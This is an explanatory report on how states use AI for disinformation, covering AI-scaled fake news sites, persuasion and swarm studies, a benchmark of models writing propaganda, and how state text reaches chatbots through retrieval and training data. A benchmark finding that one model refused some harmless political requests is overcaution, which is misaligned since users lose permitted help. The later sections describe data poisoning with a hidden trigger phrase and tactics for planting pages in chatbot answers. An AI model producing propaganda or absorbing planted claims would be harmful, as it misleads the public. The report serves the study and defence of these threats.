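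So AI matched the human propagandists whose work the site had been copying, with more than twice the output. That doubles the site's influence only if it also doubles the readers, and the data cover only what the site published. The operators may not have needed anyone to read the extra articles. Wack and colleagues think the routine ones mainly made the invented stories look like real news. The site averaged about 94 articles a day over the eight months, and a site with 150 a day probably looks no more genuine than one with 60.

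AI may have helped DCWeekly's operators more after they were caught than before. The BBC exposed the site in December 2023, and within months several similar sites appeared, posing as newspapers in other American cities. If a sponsor can replace a site this easily, exposing one does less to stop the campaign.

The operation may have changed in other ways when it switched to AI. Wack, interviewed in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025), suspects that the study understates AI's effect on disinformation but says its results don't apply to other campaigns.

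### What other operations have reached

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reviewed Russian, Chinese and pro-Indian operations for Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. It concluded that AI had made the operations faster and larger, but that quality remained low and the material got little engagement from accounts the operators didn't control. A network that laundered articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures. The operators of CopyCop, a Russian network that rewrites news articles much as DCWeekly did, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. CopyCop's posts got minimal engagement, although the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference judged its visibility very high.

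These conclusions are based only on detected operations. A patient operator who wrote good English and left no stray logos would be harder to find, so careless operations are probably overrepresented in the sample.

GoLaxy, a Chinese company that one consultancy links to the Chinese military, may be capable of more effective campaigns. In leaked documents, it claims to use AI to collect data, profile users and write messages tailored to them on a large scale. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign by November 2025. The company may have exaggerated to win customers, as Moscow's Social Design Agency did, or its campaigns may have escaped notice.

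AI companies can see what an account asked their models to do, but usually not how many people read the result, so their threat reports are weak evidence about reach. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft have all documented state-backed misuse of AI, as Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) note in *InfoOps Bench*. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported that foreign adversaries had used ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns, though it was unclear whether they were doing so for the November 2026 US midterms.

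Russia was active before those elections. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) relays a New York Times report on Operation Overload, a Kremlin-linked operation that imitates news organisations. In one week of September it released two waves of apparently AI-made videos about Democratic Senate candidates on X and Bluesky. American officials thought the campaign less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones, so cheaper production had not led to a bigger effort.

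View counts don't reliably show how many people saw such material. Fake clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and other celebrities attacking Democrats began appearing on X in early September. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reports that two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees blamed Russia for the wider campaign to discredit candidates.

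The most widely seen fake in these accounts was a probably AI-generated video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual abuse. A Russia-linked group called Storm-1516 released it on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, it had more than 850,000 views in a day before X suspended the account. Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, put the later total at 1.3 million. If each of the first 850,000 views came from a different adult, and the video worked as well as the fabricated headlines in Pennycook and colleagues' experiment, it gained about 31,000 believers nationwide. If half the views were bots or repeat viewings, it gained about 16,000.

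| Operation | Output | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|
| DCWeekly, 2023 | 2.4 times as many articles a day with AI | Tens of thousands of users repeated one invented story |
| Shadow Play, pro-China videos, 2023 | More than 4,500 videos on at least 30 YouTube channels | 120 million views, but little engagement from real users |
| Network of AI bots in the 2024 American elections | More than 130,000 posts from at least 686 accounts | Few reposts or likes |
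| CopyCop, 2025 | More than 200 new websites | Minimal engagement, disputed visibility |
| GoLaxy, to November 2025 | No campaign observed | None |
| Operation Overload, September 2026 | Two waves of videos in a week | No reliable figure |
| Storm-1516's Talarico video, October 2026 | One video | More than 850,000 views in a day |

The row on AI bots comes from *Digital Yard Signs*, a report on a network that may not have been run by a state. In the table, operations that produced more did not tend to reach larger audiences, though they differ too much for a fair comparison.

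### What the persuasion experiments measure

AI is highly persuasive in experiments, as Hackenburg and colleagues showed by comparing it with expert humans. Quelle and colleagues summarise other results. Salvi and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it knew basic demographic facts about its opponent. Akbulut and colleagues found in 2026 that models instructed to manipulate people could change those people's behaviour as well as their beliefs. The value of tailoring is less certain, since Wack and colleagues cite research that found limits to how well models personalise political messages.

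Lanoszka's sceptical argument depends on audiences discounting what adversaries tell them. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested whether people do this when the source is an AI from a rival state. In April 2026, 403 American adults each had a three-round debate with GPT-4o, which was introduced as either an American chatbot called DiscoveryAI or a Chinese one called ZhengheAI. It always argued against the participant's position. Opinions shifted substantially, and the label made no difference to the size of the shift. Before the debate, participants trusted the Chinese model's intentions less, but they accepted its arguments as readily as the American model's.

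This is a problem for Lanoszka's argument, but a smaller one than it first appears. The debates were about whether some government surveillance is necessary and whether social media makes people stupid, and China has nothing obvious to gain from winning either. People would have much more reason to suspect a Chinese chatbot that argued for Beijing's claim to Taiwan.

The larger difficulty is getting people to talk to the AI, since everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part. Suppose a sponsor wants to move the average opinion of a country with 50 million adults by one point. If a conversation moves a person by 12.9 points, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about 3.9 million people would have to talk to the AI. For the average to still be one point higher ten months later, when only 1.9 points of each person's shift remain, more than 26 million would have to. An AI could hold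 that many conversations, but the sponsor would still have to get more than half of the country's adults to take part.

Conversational AI lets a covert account reply patiently to everyone who answers a post, which a troll in 2016 could rarely do. The experiments can't show how many people would keep talking to such an account.

### Swarms and synthetic consensus

Faking widespread agreement may be a more effective use of AI than persuading people one at a time. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that groups of AI agents could make it look as if many independent people already agree, an effect called synthetic consensus. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying their tone. The accounts adapt to people's reactions,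 work across several platforms and need little human supervision. Older bots were easy to detect because they repeated the same message, but a swarm's accounts could join many different communities, use local slang and like one another's posts.

How strongly a set of posts supports a claim depends on whether the people posting decided independently. Suppose ten people in the port town post that the tap water smells of solvent. Each decides independently and is twice as likely to post this if there is a leak. A resident who starts at even odds should double the odds for each post, reaching 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of a leak. If instead one operator controls all ten accounts and would have posted the same thing whether or not there was a leak, the odds should stay even.

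The resident usually can't tell which of these situations she is in. Suppose a real neighbour would post with a probability of 0.8 if there were a leak and 0.4 if there were not. All ten would then post about 10.7% of the time if there were a leak, and about 0.01% of the time if there were not. An operator's ten accounts post every time. The right odds depend on how likely she thought it, before reading the posts, that one operator ran all ten accounts:

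| Her prior chance that one operator runs the accounts | Odds of a leak after ten posts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 to 1 |
| 1% | 11.5 to 1 |
| 10% | 2 to 1 |
| 100% | Even |

Even a 1% suspicion that an operator wrote the posts removes almost all their force as evidence, because an operator would be expected to produce ten matching posts, while a real leak rarely would. At 10%, ten posts are about as convincing as one honest post. Even if the depot had leaked, ten honest neighbours could no longer have convinced her. Swarms could therefore damage shared knowledge without persuading anybody, and people would lose the same evidence if they merely believed that swarms were common. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure for this reason.

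Many readers will be less careful and simply count the posts. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested how 1,200 people responded to repeated posts from two real American campaigns, one about a stolen election and one about Covid-19. Some participants saw identical copies, some saw versions reworded by GPT-3.5, and a control group saw neither. Compared with the control group, those who saw the reworded posts thought more people agreed with the campaign's general story, by 1.7 points. The increase for identical copies was 1.2 points, which could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two kinds. Neither kind significantly raised belief in the claims across the whole sample, but reworded posts raised Republicans' belief in the exact claims more than Democrats'.

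Rewording had two other advantages for a sponsor. People were less willing to share a post after seeing identical copies, but rewording largely avoided this. Software for detecting AI-written text performed poorly on the reworded posts. The effect on perceived agreement was larger among people who knew less about the subject, which suggests that synthetic consensus would work best on new or obscure topics. But participants saw isolated posts in one session, whereas a swarm would use accounts that people had known for months.

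Schroeder and colleagues separate what has happened from what they expect. They report deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, fabricated news outlets that now influence debates, laboratory evidence that AI shifts beliefs, and the Pravda network's apparent attempts to get its text into language models. Their claims about swarms that settle in communities for years, run millions of small tests or wear down trust in electoral commissions are forecasts. They call the harms conditional and expect people to limit some of them by moving to smaller groups and verified news outlets.

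Much of the forecast depends on why earlier operations failed. Schroeder and colleagues accept that the Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but see this as an example of the limits of human labour, which they say AI can help overcome. Labour does not seem to have been the main limit, though. In Eady and colleagues' study, a tiny share of users accounted for most of the exposure, so more posts of the same kind would mostly have reached the same people. An AI swarm would help only if it also reached new audiences, as its ability to infiltrate communities is supposed to allow.

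The network in *Digital Yard Signs* is an early, crude version of this. Its bots posted only replies in real users' threads, which guaranteed some views with little effort and no need to attract followers. But the replies got few reposts or likes.

### Willing models and simulated campaigns

A sponsor also needs a model that will write disinformation on request, and Quelle and colleagues built a benchmark, InfoOpsBench, to measure how often models do. Each week their software collects about a million items from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, extracts the harmful claims and selects 50 new ones. The researchers then ask 17 models to write social media posts promoting each claim, and another model judges the answers. A model's integrity score is the share of its answers that neither repeated the claim at full strength nor made it worse.

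Scores in July 2026 ranged from 9.3% for Mistral's Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and model size did not explain the differences. The small Mistral models often invented details that made a claim more harmful. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but it repeated the claim without weakening it in 44.5% of its answers.

A high score can partly reflect reluctance to write about politics at all. Claude Haiku 4.5 fully complied with only 70% of requests for posts about harmless facts, such as Paris hosting the 2024 Olympics. Censorship can also be mistaken for caution. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the requests about harmless facts but only 18% of those about well-founded criticisms of China.

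A determined sponsor can choose the most willing model, so refusals by the others mainly hinder careless or lazy operators. The benchmark also covers only English, and safeguards tend to be weaker in other languages. Quelle and colleagues say that they measure models' willingness, not their effect on beliefs.

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to follow a campaign from its first post to its effect inside a simulated social network. In each main test, language models played 10,000 ordinary users and 1,000 influence operators. The researchers ran each simulation 13 times with the operators and 13 times without, and compared how far the ordinary users' opinions moved on a scale from 0 to 10. One campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336.

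These numbers follow partly from a formula that the researchers chose. Each time a simulated user meets a relevant post, the formula shifts the user's opinion by the post's persuasiveness, as judged by a model, multiplied by factors such as the user's trust in the source. It discounts repeated views of the same post but counts a reworded version as new, which gives rewording a built-in advantage that Dash and colleagues did not clearly find in real people. The operators also made up one account in eleven and had contact with about half of the users. Whether a real sponsor could reach that many people is disputed, and the simulation doesn't test it. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion.

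The simulation is more useful for how it keeps records. Its software logs separately whether a post exists, whether a user could see it, whether the user saw it and whether the user's opinion then changed. Most evidence about real operations covers only whether posts exist, with some unreliable view counts.

### Cheap posts and scarce attention

AI has clearly reduced the cost of a campaign. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Internet Research Agency's team of 400 published almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its 2016 operation. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* cites an estimate that AI-made posts cost $1 to $3 each in 2026. At $2 a post, 1,000 items a week cost about $104,000 a year. If each of the 400 staff cost $1,000 a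 month, the human version would have cost $4.8 million a year, or 46 times as much. The $1,000 figure is a guess, the staff also ran accounts and groups, and the price per post comes from the co-founder of an AI advertising company, who has reason to make such posts sound cheap. But even if the ratio were five times too high, the human version would still have cost about nine times as much.

AI's lower costs matter most because they let a campaign last longer. In the model of fading effects, the damage stays at its ceiling only while the campaign continues. A sponsor with a small budget might once have had to stop after a year, but with AI it can continue indefinitely. The ceiling rises only if the campaign does more damage each month, either by reaching more readers or by affecting each one more. Sceptics think neither will happen, because attention is scarce and people who want falsehoods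 already have plenty.

The best answer to them is that influence may depend on rare successes. Suppose one post in 10,000 reaches a million people and the rest reach almost nobody. A sponsor that publishes 1,000 posts a week would have a success about every ten weeks, and one that publishes 2,400 would have one about every four. Most posts would still fail, so publishing more could increase influence even with the low engagement that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found.

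But others are publishing more too. The Decoder describes AI-generated influencers who praised Donald Trump before the midterms, some with more than 35,000 followers and posts that got over half a million views. Nobody has established who runs them, and TikTok says they are spammers looking for engagement. If everyone's output rises 2.4 times while total attention stays the same, each post's chance of success falls to one in 24,000, and the sponsor is back to one success every ten weeks. The Talarico video also suggests that timing and a damaging accusation can matter more than quantity.

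Competition is weaker where people have little else to read, as in the port town during the outbreak. A sponsor that could never afford a Swahili writer can now publish in Swahili, and CopyCop's fake fact-checkers already publish in it. Extra volume could reach people there whom no campaign had reached before, even if it achieves nothing in English.

A campaign like DCWeekly's, whose output jumped on a known date, could show whether influence rises with volume. Researchers would need to count the site's real readers before and after that date, excluding bots and the operators' own accounts. Suppose output rose 2.4 times and each reader was still as likely to believe the invented stories. If readers went from 10,000 to 24,000 a day, influence would have risen in step with volume. If readers stayed at 10,000, AI would have added text without adding influence. Researchers could also count the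 share of a sponsor's posts that reach a threshold such as 100,000 real people. If that share holds steady as output grows, more posts will reach that many people. Platforms have much of the data for both counts, since they can see which accounts viewed a post and often which of those accounts were fake.

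## How state-made text gets into chatbots' answers

A state whose websites have almost no human readers can still reach people if chatbots repeat what the sites publish. Chatbots can get the text from a live web search, known as retrieval, or from their training data. Most of the alarm has been about retrieval, where researchers' estimates of the share of bad answers range from 5% to 70%. The evidence on training data is in some ways more worrying, because the governments with the largest effect may not have been trying to influence AI.

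### A network with almost no readers

The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, a group of pro-Kremlin websites named after the Russian word for truth. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes about 150 of them. Around 70 target European countries, in languages including Irish and Finnish, and about 40 target cities and regions of Ukraine. Others focus on themes such as NATO or Donald Trump. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

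The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, estimated that the network publishes more than 3 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels had 43 followers on average. The non-profit concluded that the articles were probably meant for AI systems and called the tactic "LLM grooming". That is a reasonable guess, but a contractor paid by the article would also produce many articles that nobody reads.

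Other evidence shows more clearly that propagandists intend to influence chatbots. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, the contractor behind Doppelgänger. According to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), the plans included reference sites that looked like Wikipedia and about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, meant to influence search engines and chatbots. The agency has a record of overstating its achievements, but the plans show what it was offering its clients.

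### How a planted page reaches an answer

Suppose a parent in the port town asks a chatbot whether solvent from the navy's depot got into the tap water. The chatbot's web search favours pages that match the question, and the sponsor's pages match almost every word. The health service's bulletin is about shellfish and doesn't mention solvent or the depot, so the search may not return it. The model then writes a fluent answer from the search results, without anyone having to tamper with the model.

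A sponsor can also make its pages easier for software to collect and use. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) describes an audit of web pages belonging to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company. It found that 98% of the pages placed no limit on how much text AI companies' crawlers could take. The articles were full of statistics, rarely hedged, and cited invented chains of sources, which models tend to treat as signs of authority. Marketing firms sell similar techniques to ordinary brands under the name "generative engine optimisation".

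### Why the audits disagree

NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Its analysts asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. Six of the ten chatbots answered the question "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" as if he had banned it, which he had not.

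*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) reports a much lower figure. The researchers gave each of 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

A third audit, *GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026) from the British think tank Demos, tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, including one that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products. Of 3,000 answers, 16.6% endorsed the claim or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without warning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected the claim.

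The highest figure comes from the Global Disinformation Index, which also rates news sites. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. About 70% of each model's answers repeated a contested or false claim.

| Audit | Answers | Questions | What counted against the chatbot | Share |
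|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 from ten chatbots | 15 false claims, each asked three ways | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tests in April 2025 | 416 from four chatbots | 13 prompts, both broad and obscure | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Miller and colleagues, 2026 | 3,000 from five models | 50 lurid claims from one source | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
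| GDI, October 2026 | 256 from two models | Subjects with little other coverage | Repeating the claim in any way | 70–71% |

Much of the spread comes from coding, the rules researchers use to sort the answers. GDI recorded how each answer presented the claim, so its results can be recalculated under stricter or looser rules. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of answers, repeated it without flagging or contradicting it in 28%, and stated it as true in 20%. For Mistral, the figures were 71%, 57% and 34%. Under different rules, the same Claude answers could therefore be reported as 70%, 28% or 20%.

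The looser rules count some good answers as bad. If a resident asks about the solvent story, the chatbot might reply that some websites allege a leak but that it can find no confirmation. NewsGuard's rule would probably count that reply as misinformation, even though a careful librarian might say the same thing.

Chatbots' answers also depend on the prompt. A third of NewsGuard's prompts deliberately requested misinformation, so its test partly measured how readily a model writes propaganda on request, as Quelle and colleagues' benchmark does. Such requests can't explain all the results, since the Truth Social question only contained a false assumption. DW reports that in a later NewsGuard test, chatbots confirmed fake news in just over a quarter of 2,100 answers. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told DW that innocent questions produced misinformation too.

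The studies also tested different products. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* used the public web versions of the chatbots, while Miller and colleagues tested raw models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2. Nilsson-Julien, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports OpenAI's objection that its model had since been retired and was never the one in the public ChatGPT. Mistral made a similar point about its own product. These are fair objections to applying the 16.6% figure to ordinary users, though many companies build services on small, cheap models like these.

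None of these figures measures the Pravda network's own influence. In NewsGuard's audit, only 56 of the 450 answers linked to the network, and some of those debunked the claim. Chatbots that did not link to it may have found the same falsehoods on RT or elsewhere. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot, but Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood.

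The 416 answers in that audit also provide less evidence than 416 independent answers would. Repeated runs of the same prompt usually gave the same result, so four or five prompts, each answered eight times by Copilot, would produce about as many Pravda links as the 34 in the audit. With so few prompts, replacing two or three could have changed the 8% figure considerably.

Some audits test whether chatbots supply state-made material, not whether anyone believes it. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, found that most chatbots will give users material from Russian outlets the EU has sanctioned. A journalist studying RT might want that material, but it becomes a problem when the user doesn't learn who produced it.

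### Data voids and grooming

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* argues that chatbots cite Kremlin sites because nothing better is available, and that there is little evidence of successful grooming. The researchers reason that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would appear in answers to all sorts of questions. Instead, 14 links came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 from prompts the researchers had written to match obscure Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda links.

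Sadeghi (2025), NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, accepts much of this, writing in *AI and Data Voids* that chatbots do well on events that the press has covered heavily. Every chatbot tested except the Chinese DeepSeek identified the massacre of civilians at Bucha as a Russian atrocity. But several repeated a story that a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. Hansen didn't exist, so newspapers had no reason to write about him.

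The two explanations can both be true, since a data void is an obvious place for a sponsor to try grooming. A sponsor can also create the void by inventing an event. One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. It had not, and journalists don't routinely report that a town hasn't been captured, so only Russian state media covered the subject. Mistral, asked eight times, sometimes answered yes without qualification and once answered that it had found no evidence of the capture. Finding Pravda links only on obscure subjects is therefore to be expected with or without grooming.

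Testing whether the volume of articles matters would help tell the two apart, but none of the audits did this. If one page is enough to fill a void, the other 3 million articles a year achieve little, and the sceptics are right that the network's size is a poor guide to its influence.

The sceptics' better point is that chatbots may seldom repeat state-made text, because a user has to ask something specific about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards then have to fail. Researchers have very little data on what people ask chatbots, so they can't say how often this happens. It is probably rare on an ordinary day, but it would not have been rare in the port town in the week of the outbreak.

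The problem seems worse in small languages. Sadeghi describes tests by *The Times* of London and a Nordic research centre in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. NewsGuard sells a product that protects chatbots from false claims, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but it did not run those tests.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared four models' answers with and without access to state media, which audits can't do. They asked the models which country a disputed territory such as Crimea belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim it, and varied what the models could retrieve. When the models retrieved Wikipedia, their English answers usually agreed better with its account of who controls the territory. When they retrieved state media, agreement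 with that account fell in 8 of 16 settings and rose in 2.

The effect was strongest when a model answering in a country's language retrieved only that state's English-language outlets, which governments aim at foreigners. In that setup, two of the models gave sharply different answers depending on the language of the question. Mixing state media from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages, but less accurate. The models were old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and newer models may weigh sources better. GDI's results suggest that some do. Claude retrieved more Russian state pages than Mistral but was much more likely to flag or contradict the claims it took from them.

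### What the web archives contain

A model keeps no record of where it learned something, so researchers search the archives that developers use for training data. The largest public one is Common Crawl, which releases a collection of roughly 2 billion web pages each month. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, searched it for state propaganda. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

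The growth is startling, but 40,000 pages are only one in 50,000 of a single monthly release. Developers also filter Common Crawl before they use it, so a page in it may never reach a model. To see which text had reached one, DFRLab gave the opening of a known article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and checked whether it continued the text word for word. A model can rarely do this unless the article appeared many times in its training data.

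| Source | In Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on "biolabs" in Ukraine, January 2023 | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Pravda network, English-language site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not testable, since most pages are newer than the model |
| Doppelgänger's "Reliable Russian News" | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Many sites, but the pages checked held no article text | No |
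| Press release from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, March 2023 | Yes, through Glassbridge sites | Almost word for word |

Common Crawl saved Glassbridge's pages without their text, because the pages load it with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run. The CGTN press release got through because it was on plain pages. Doppelgänger's text was readable but still left no trace, perhaps because Meta's filters removed it.

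DFRLab's conclusion that propaganda has "already" compromised training data goes further than these tests support. A model that can recite an RT article may also have learned that RT's biolabs story is false. The tests show that state-made text gets past at least one major developer's filters, but not that it changes what a chatbot tells its users. The best evidence for that comes from China.

### Six studies of Chinese state media

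Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), traced state-controlled text from the web into commercial chatbots' answers. China suits this research because its Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print, so researchers can recognise the state's wording elsewhere. The team collected 530,694 scripted newspaper articles and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

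In their first study, they searched CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages, for long sequences of words that also appeared in the state's text. Of its 189 million Chinese-language documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were on other parts of the web, where a reader would have had no way to tell whose words they were.

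Companies don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on this text. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of the state's articles and gave models the first ten words. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

The third study tested cause and effect by giving Llama 2 13B, a small model trained on little Chinese text, extra training on scripted articles, on other state-controlled news about the same subjects, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. The researchers asked it in Chinese about China's leaders and political system, and compared its answers with the original model's. If the training made no difference, the new answers would be more favourable half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, they were more favourable almost 80%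 of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes, while the answer from the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles was that China was a democracy.

This is the only one of the six studies that changed the training, but it exaggerates what happens in practice. A commercial model is trained on the state's articles mixed in with trillions of other words, whereas this one was trained on thousands of those articles in a row at the end. "More favourable" also indicates only which answer leaned further towards Beijing, not how far.

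The fourth study looked for the same pattern in commercial models, on the assumption that they draw more on Chinese text when answering questions in Chinese. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. When another model did the judging, the figure was higher for larger models, at 73% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o. The fifth study found the same tilt with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

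The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of their main language. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the freest countries, there was little difference, or the English answers were slightly more favourable.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of these results has other possible explanations. Countries without a free press differ from free ones in many ways, and people writing in Chinese may write more favorably about China for their own reasons. The control questions rule out a general tendency to give positive answers in Chinese, and the third study shows that the state's text can produce the effect. Settling the matter would require a comparison with a commercial model trained without that text, which nobody has. The researchers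 repeated three of the studies on the newest models available in 2026, so the pattern isn't confined to GPT-3.5.

### Influence that nobody aimed at AI

Waight and colleagues stress that this influence "does not necessarily require intent". The Publicity Department wrote its scripts for Chinese newspaper readers, yet they ended up in millions of training documents. The Pravda network, which seems to have been built to influence chatbots, had 40,000 English pages in Common Crawl after a year of rapid growth. The two collections are too different to compare strictly, but the gap makes sense because a government that controls a country's press can fill a language with its own wording, have other people copy it, and remove text that disagrees.

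Censorship may matter as much as propaganda, since a model can't learn from criticism that nobody was able to publish. Good publishers can also deprive models of reliable text, without intending to censor anything, when they keep their pages out of web archives. Li and colleagues sorted state-funded media in English web archives into outlets that governments control and outlets with editorial independence, such as the BBC. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The sharpest rise came after mid-2024, when independent publishers began to block the software that collects pages for archives.

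The rise to 93% mostly reflects a fall in independent outlets' pages, from 0.22% of the English pages in the archive to 0.01%. Controlled outlets' pages barely changed, from about 0.14% to 0.18%, and state-funded media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. Li and colleagues also applied 2025 labels to every year, and by then their source had reclassified the American government's foreign broadcasters, such as Voice of America, as controlled. With 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

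State-made text makes up a larger share of the data in small languages. State media account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in a widely used dataset, and controlled outlets wrote more than half of those pages. A chatbot that answers in Uyghur has learned the language to a large extent from a government, and its users have few other sources to check its answers against.

### What 250 documents can do

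People who worry about grooming often cite an October 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. DFRLab summarises it as showing that 250 malicious documents can compromise the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters. If 250 documents were also enough to change which claims a model presents as true, the Pravda network would have published enough in its first hour.

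The World Economic Forum more accurately calls the result "a hidden vulnerability". Models trained on the planted documents produced gibberish whenever a particular odd phrase appeared in the prompt, and otherwise behaved normally. The researchers found that about the same number of documents worked for small and larger models, so collecting more ordinary text doesn't dilute the attack. This is a serious security problem because an attacker might be able to plant something worse than gibberish.

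Planting a false belief is different because other text competes with the false claim. No ordinary web page contains the odd phrase, so the model learned about it only from the 250 documents. Thousands of pages discuss who shot the prisoners at Katyn, and 250 new ones blaming the Germans would be a small minority. Models don't simply count pages, but a claim that most of the training data on the subject contradicts should need far more than 250 documents for the model to adopt it.

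The comparison is closer for obscure topics, where little other text contradicts the false claim. If 250 pages say that solvent leaked in the port town and one scanned bulletin blames shellfish, little in the training data would lead a model to favor the bulletin's account. The study didn't test this case. It suggests that planting an obscure falsehood may be feasible, but it provides almost no evidence about changing what a model says on a well-known subject.

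### Taking it out again

If a chatbot retrieves a bad page, its developer can block the site the same day, but this removes links to the site more reliably than it removes the false claim from answers. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers for which it retrieved any of them fell from 30 of 34 to 1 of 34. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, though a test this small could miss a real effect. NewsGuard similarly found in May 2025 that some chatbots had stopped citing the Pravda network but still repeated Russian falsehoods from other sites. The network only copies material from elsewhere, so blocking it leaves the originals available, and it can register new addresses faster than anyone can list them.

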